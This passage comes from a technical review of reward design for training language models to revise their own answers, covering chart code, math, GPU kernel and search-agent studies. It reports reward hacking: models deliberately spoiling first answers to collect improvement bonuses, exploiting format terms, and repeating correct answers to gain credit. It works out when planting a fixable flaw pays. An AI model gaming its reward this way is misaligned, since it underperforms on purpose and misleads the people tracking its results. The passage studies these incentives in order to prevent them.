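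| Revision only, then whole runs with final score only | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| Revision only, then whole runs with bonus and first answer | 83.7 | 83.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 81.1 |

The second row is the clearest published case of a model spoiling its first answers. The bonus was only 0.1, but a poor first answer was not penalized, and more than a third of the first programs failed to run. Final scores were slightly higher than without the bonus, so a team that tracked only final scores would have seen an improvement.

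Rewarding the first answer as well raised its score to 85.0, the highest in the table, and in practice stopped the model from spoiling that answer. But it also brought back behaviour collapse. The model repeated its code more than half the time, and revision barely improved charts that had already rendered.

In theory, this design does not completely remove the incentive. Lowering the first score by d reduces the reward by 0.5d, while any improvement earns a bonus of 0.1. A planted flaw therefore increases the total reward if it lowers the first score by less than 0.2 and the model can reliably fix it. The trained model doesn't seem to have learned to do this. A bonus proportional to the gain avoids the problem as long as the weight on the first answer is at least as large as the weight on the bonus. CoCoS does not meet this condition, and the SAM3 baseline that Mehrab and colleagues used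 protects the first answer in a different way.

The collapse did little harm here, since the model that mostly repeated itself finished at 85.5, half a point behind the best version. That loss may be acceptable to a team that only wants good final answers from one revision.

### Training the revision alone

If the model is never trained on its first answer, no reward can teach it to spoil that answer. Tang and colleagues train only on revisions in the first of two reinforcement-learning stages. For each chart, the current model writes one first answer and eight revisions of it, and GRPO compares the revisions to update the model. In the second stage, the model writes eight complete runs and is trained on both the first answer and the revision in each, using the final score.

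An ordinary improvement bonus has no effect in the first stage. All eight revisions share the same r0, so the bonus only shifts and rescales their rewards, and the group-relative advantage cancels both changes.

A stagnation penalty does not cancel in this way. If a designer kept ReflexiCoder's improvement signal and trained only the revision, a revision that lost one test in 20 would still earn more than one that left a failing program unchanged. Training only the revision protects the first answer, but the designer has to deal with the other two incentives separately.

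Before either stage, Tang and colleagues had to teach the model to revise at all. Training on 160,000 pairs of charts and programs had left it repeating its first answer 81.5 percent of the time. Adding 7,000 example conversations in which the second program was clearly better cut repetition to 2.3 percent, but the model's own revisions still made working charts worse on average. Whole-run training leads to repetition because a typical change lowers the score, so repeating the answer is the best available strategy.

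Training the revision alone weakened that habit. The model improved 14.4 percent of charts and repeated its code on 16.8 percent. It also made 8.4 percent worse, about three times the rate under whole-run training, so this stage does not protect good answers. The second stage raised both scores and kept most of the ability to revise, but repetition rose to 21.6 percent and might rise further with longer training. Rewarding only the final score worked best in this stage. Adding the bonus and the first answer's score to the reward brought repetition to 81.1 percent. Part of the two-stage version's lead over the single-stage versions may come from its additional training.

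Tang and colleagues then trained a full version whose reward also included ratings from a larger model, and compared it with a model trained to answer only once. The single-answer model scored 84.3 on the measure above and 83.7 on a broader rating by GPT-4o. The two-answer model's first answers scored 83.5 and 81.2, and its revisions scored 84.8 and 84.7. Its first answers were therefore worse than the single-answer model's, and it scored higher, by 0.5 and 1.0 points, only after revising.

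*iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2026) also trains only the revision, but for a different purpose. For each mathematics problem, the model writes four drafts. The highest-scoring draft is added to the prompt, the model writes four new solutions, and GRPO trains the model only on these, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Ordinary GRPO sampled eight solutions per problem, the same total. Accuracy averaged over six benchmarks rose from 41.1 to 45.0 percent on an 8-billion-parameter general model, and by 1.1 to 1.7 points on four models already strong in mathematics.

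These gains are in single answers, because the trained model receives no draft when people use it. It isn't clear how much it learned about correction. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of N drafts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each draft independently has a 50 percent chance of being correct, at least one of four drafts will be correct 94 percent of the time, and the model could then earn full reward by copying it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues do not report how often the model copied. Their results show that practice at revising can improve first answers without any reward for improvement.

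### Crediting each answer with later scores

Whole-run training gives a poor first answer full credit for a later success, and separate credit gives it none. *Kevin*, the model that writes programs for graphics chips, uses something in between. Baronio and colleagues credit attempt t with its own score and a discounted share of later ones, using either the sum or the maximum:

sum: R_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + ...

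maximum: R_t = the largest of r_t, γr_{t+1}, γ²r_{t+2}, ...

Neither formula subtracts an earlier score. With right-or-wrong answers and γ = 0.4, a wrong first answer gets 0.4 credit if the second is right. A right first answer followed by a right second answer gets 1.4 under the sum and 1 under the maximum. A model that deliberately worsens its first answer therefore gets less credit for it, unless the change makes later answers much better, which the designers wanted to reward.

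The researchers tried both formulas with discounts of 0.4 and 0.8, and tested each model on 16 parallel runs of eight attempts. The sum with 0.4 did best over eight attempts, although its first attempts were slower and less often correct than those of the other versions. The maximum with 0.8 did better when the model had fewer attempts. They chose the sum with 0.4 for the final model, *Kevin*, and compared it with a model trained on single attempts. *Kevin*'s best programs averaged 1.10 times the speed of the reference code, compared with 0.85 for the other model's, and both models solved 82 percent of the tasks. When each model instead made 128 separate single attempts, *Kevin* averaged 0.65 and the other model 0.70.

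This experiment could not reveal one weakness of the sum, because every run had a fixed number of attempts. If the model could choose when to stop, its first correct answer would earn a credit of 1.62 if three more correct answers followed, but only 1 if it stopped immediately. The model would gain by repeating a correct answer, as the imitation agents did by prolonging an episode to collect positive rewards. Using the maximum instead of the sum avoids this. The experiment also can't show whether the model gives up good answers, because the test counted the fastest correct program in each run, wherever it appeared. Without a verifier to identify correct answers, the model's last answer would be the one that counts.

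Crediting each turn with only its own reward can make training collapse, as it did in Qian and colleagues' implementation, so they dropped this option. They explain that a useful question to the user often earns no reward itself but makes a later success possible. Their formula may have made the problem worse because it subtracts the average reward of whole runs from the reward of a single turn, so a turn that earns 0 gets a negative advantage even in the most successful run. Comparing each answer with others in the same position, as *MTDrive* does, avoids that mismatch.

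### Paying the extra terms only for correct answers

A correctness gate withholds the extra reward terms when the final answer is wrong. Verma's search agent stopped exploiting its extra terms once their size depended on how correct the answer was. Verma recommends making the format reward depend on correctness too if it rises while accuracy stays at zero.

If ReflexiCoder kept its format point but gave the quality and efficiency terms only to runs whose final program passes every test, every failing run in the correct format would earn 1.00. A run would no longer earn more by going from 10 of 20 tests passed to 9, so this change would remove the most serious incentive to make an answer worse.

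The gate does not discourage the model from spoiling its first answer, because repaired runs pass it too. Spoiling becomes slightly less risky, because a failed repair now earns 1.00 instead of 0.75, and the repair rate above which spoiling increases the expected reward falls from 59 to 55 percent. For the same reason, the model would stop a little earlier. With a 20 percent chance of repairing a failing program, it should stop once it is 45 percent sure that its program is right, down from 48 percent.

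The gate also discards information. When every program in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing, even if one program came close. Verma addressed a similar problem by replacing the right-or-wrong score with a measure of how much the answer overlaps with the correct one. Gating a penalty on behaviour, such as repeated searches, has another drawback, because the penalty then doesn't apply when the answer is wrong.

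### Dropping the added terms

The simplest design rewards only the final answer. This removes all three incentives and lets the model choose whether to revise. In the chart experiments, it produced a revision score of 83.9, close to the 84.3 with the bonus, and far better first answers. ReflexiCoder's full reward outperformed a plain pass-or-fail reward, but that comparison doesn't show which term was responsible.

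The quality of single answers can fall even under a plain reward. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on multi-turn tasks and rewarded only the outcome. On programming problems with up to ten turns, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 during training, while the average quality of a single step fell by 0.097. Given the same situation, the trained model chose a better next step than the original model in only 46.8 percent of cases, but in 67.3 percent after the researchers inserted a deliberate error. Training had mostly improved the model's ability to recover from errors. The reward did not favour a bad start, so a fall in first-answer quality does not prove that an improvement bonus caused it.

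Zhu and colleagues vary the number of turns during training. For each task, they set a limit between 10 and 100 percent of the usual number, tell the model the limit, and give no reward if it runs out of turns. Because the model sometimes has only one turn, it has to try to succeed on the first. They measured how often at least one of eight runs succeeded. On programming problems with a quarter of the usual turns, varying the limit raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 29.2 to 38.1 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for the untrained model. With all ten turns, the rate rose from 59.0 to 61.2 percent.

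Tang and colleagues tried something similar, training on single answers half the time, but their model repeated its code in 63 percent of cases. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues' agents often need several turns to finish a task, whereas a chart model can score well by submitting the same program twice. Varying the number of turns looks like a good way to protect first answers, but it can't be relied on to teach correction.

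Training with a plain reward may also disappoint for reasons unrelated to the reward. Verma's search agent, trained on correctness alone, stopped improving before it matched a smaller published model. Part of the cause was a limit on turns that cut the agent off before it could finish. Raising the limit to four improved accuracy by about 15 points on questions that needed several searches.

### What a training team should log

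Final accuracy and total reward can both rise while a model learns any of these habits. The following measurements would expose them.

- First-answer accuracy in revision mode, using the same instructions that make the model revise, alongside the accuracy of a model trained to answer once. In the chart experiment, the bonus lowered the first score by 15.1 points while the final score rose by 0.4. A separate single-answer test, like the one published for ReflexiCoder, could miss this.

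- The wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong rates, both as shares of all problems, and the share of answers left unchanged. If scores are graded, the team should also count the tests that each revision repairs and breaks. An improvement rate of 87.5 percent looks excellent until someone checks the first answers. Giving the original and trained models the same first answers shows whether revising itself has improved, but the team also needs the rates on the model's own answers, because Kumar and colleagues found that a model can get better at one and worse at the other.

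- The number of revisions by difficulty, with difficulty measured by how often the original model solves each problem. The useful companion figure is the share of runs that stop on a wrong answer. Forcing a sample of those runs to continue would show how many correct answers the model misses by stopping.

- The share of groups in which every final answer has the same score but the rewards differ. In these groups, the added terms alone decide what GRPO reinforces.

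- Each term of the reward, plotted against quality on problems kept out of training and scored by a verifier that training did not use. The test set has to be large enough to trust. One ranking that Verma had based on 36 samples changed order when the test grew to 500.
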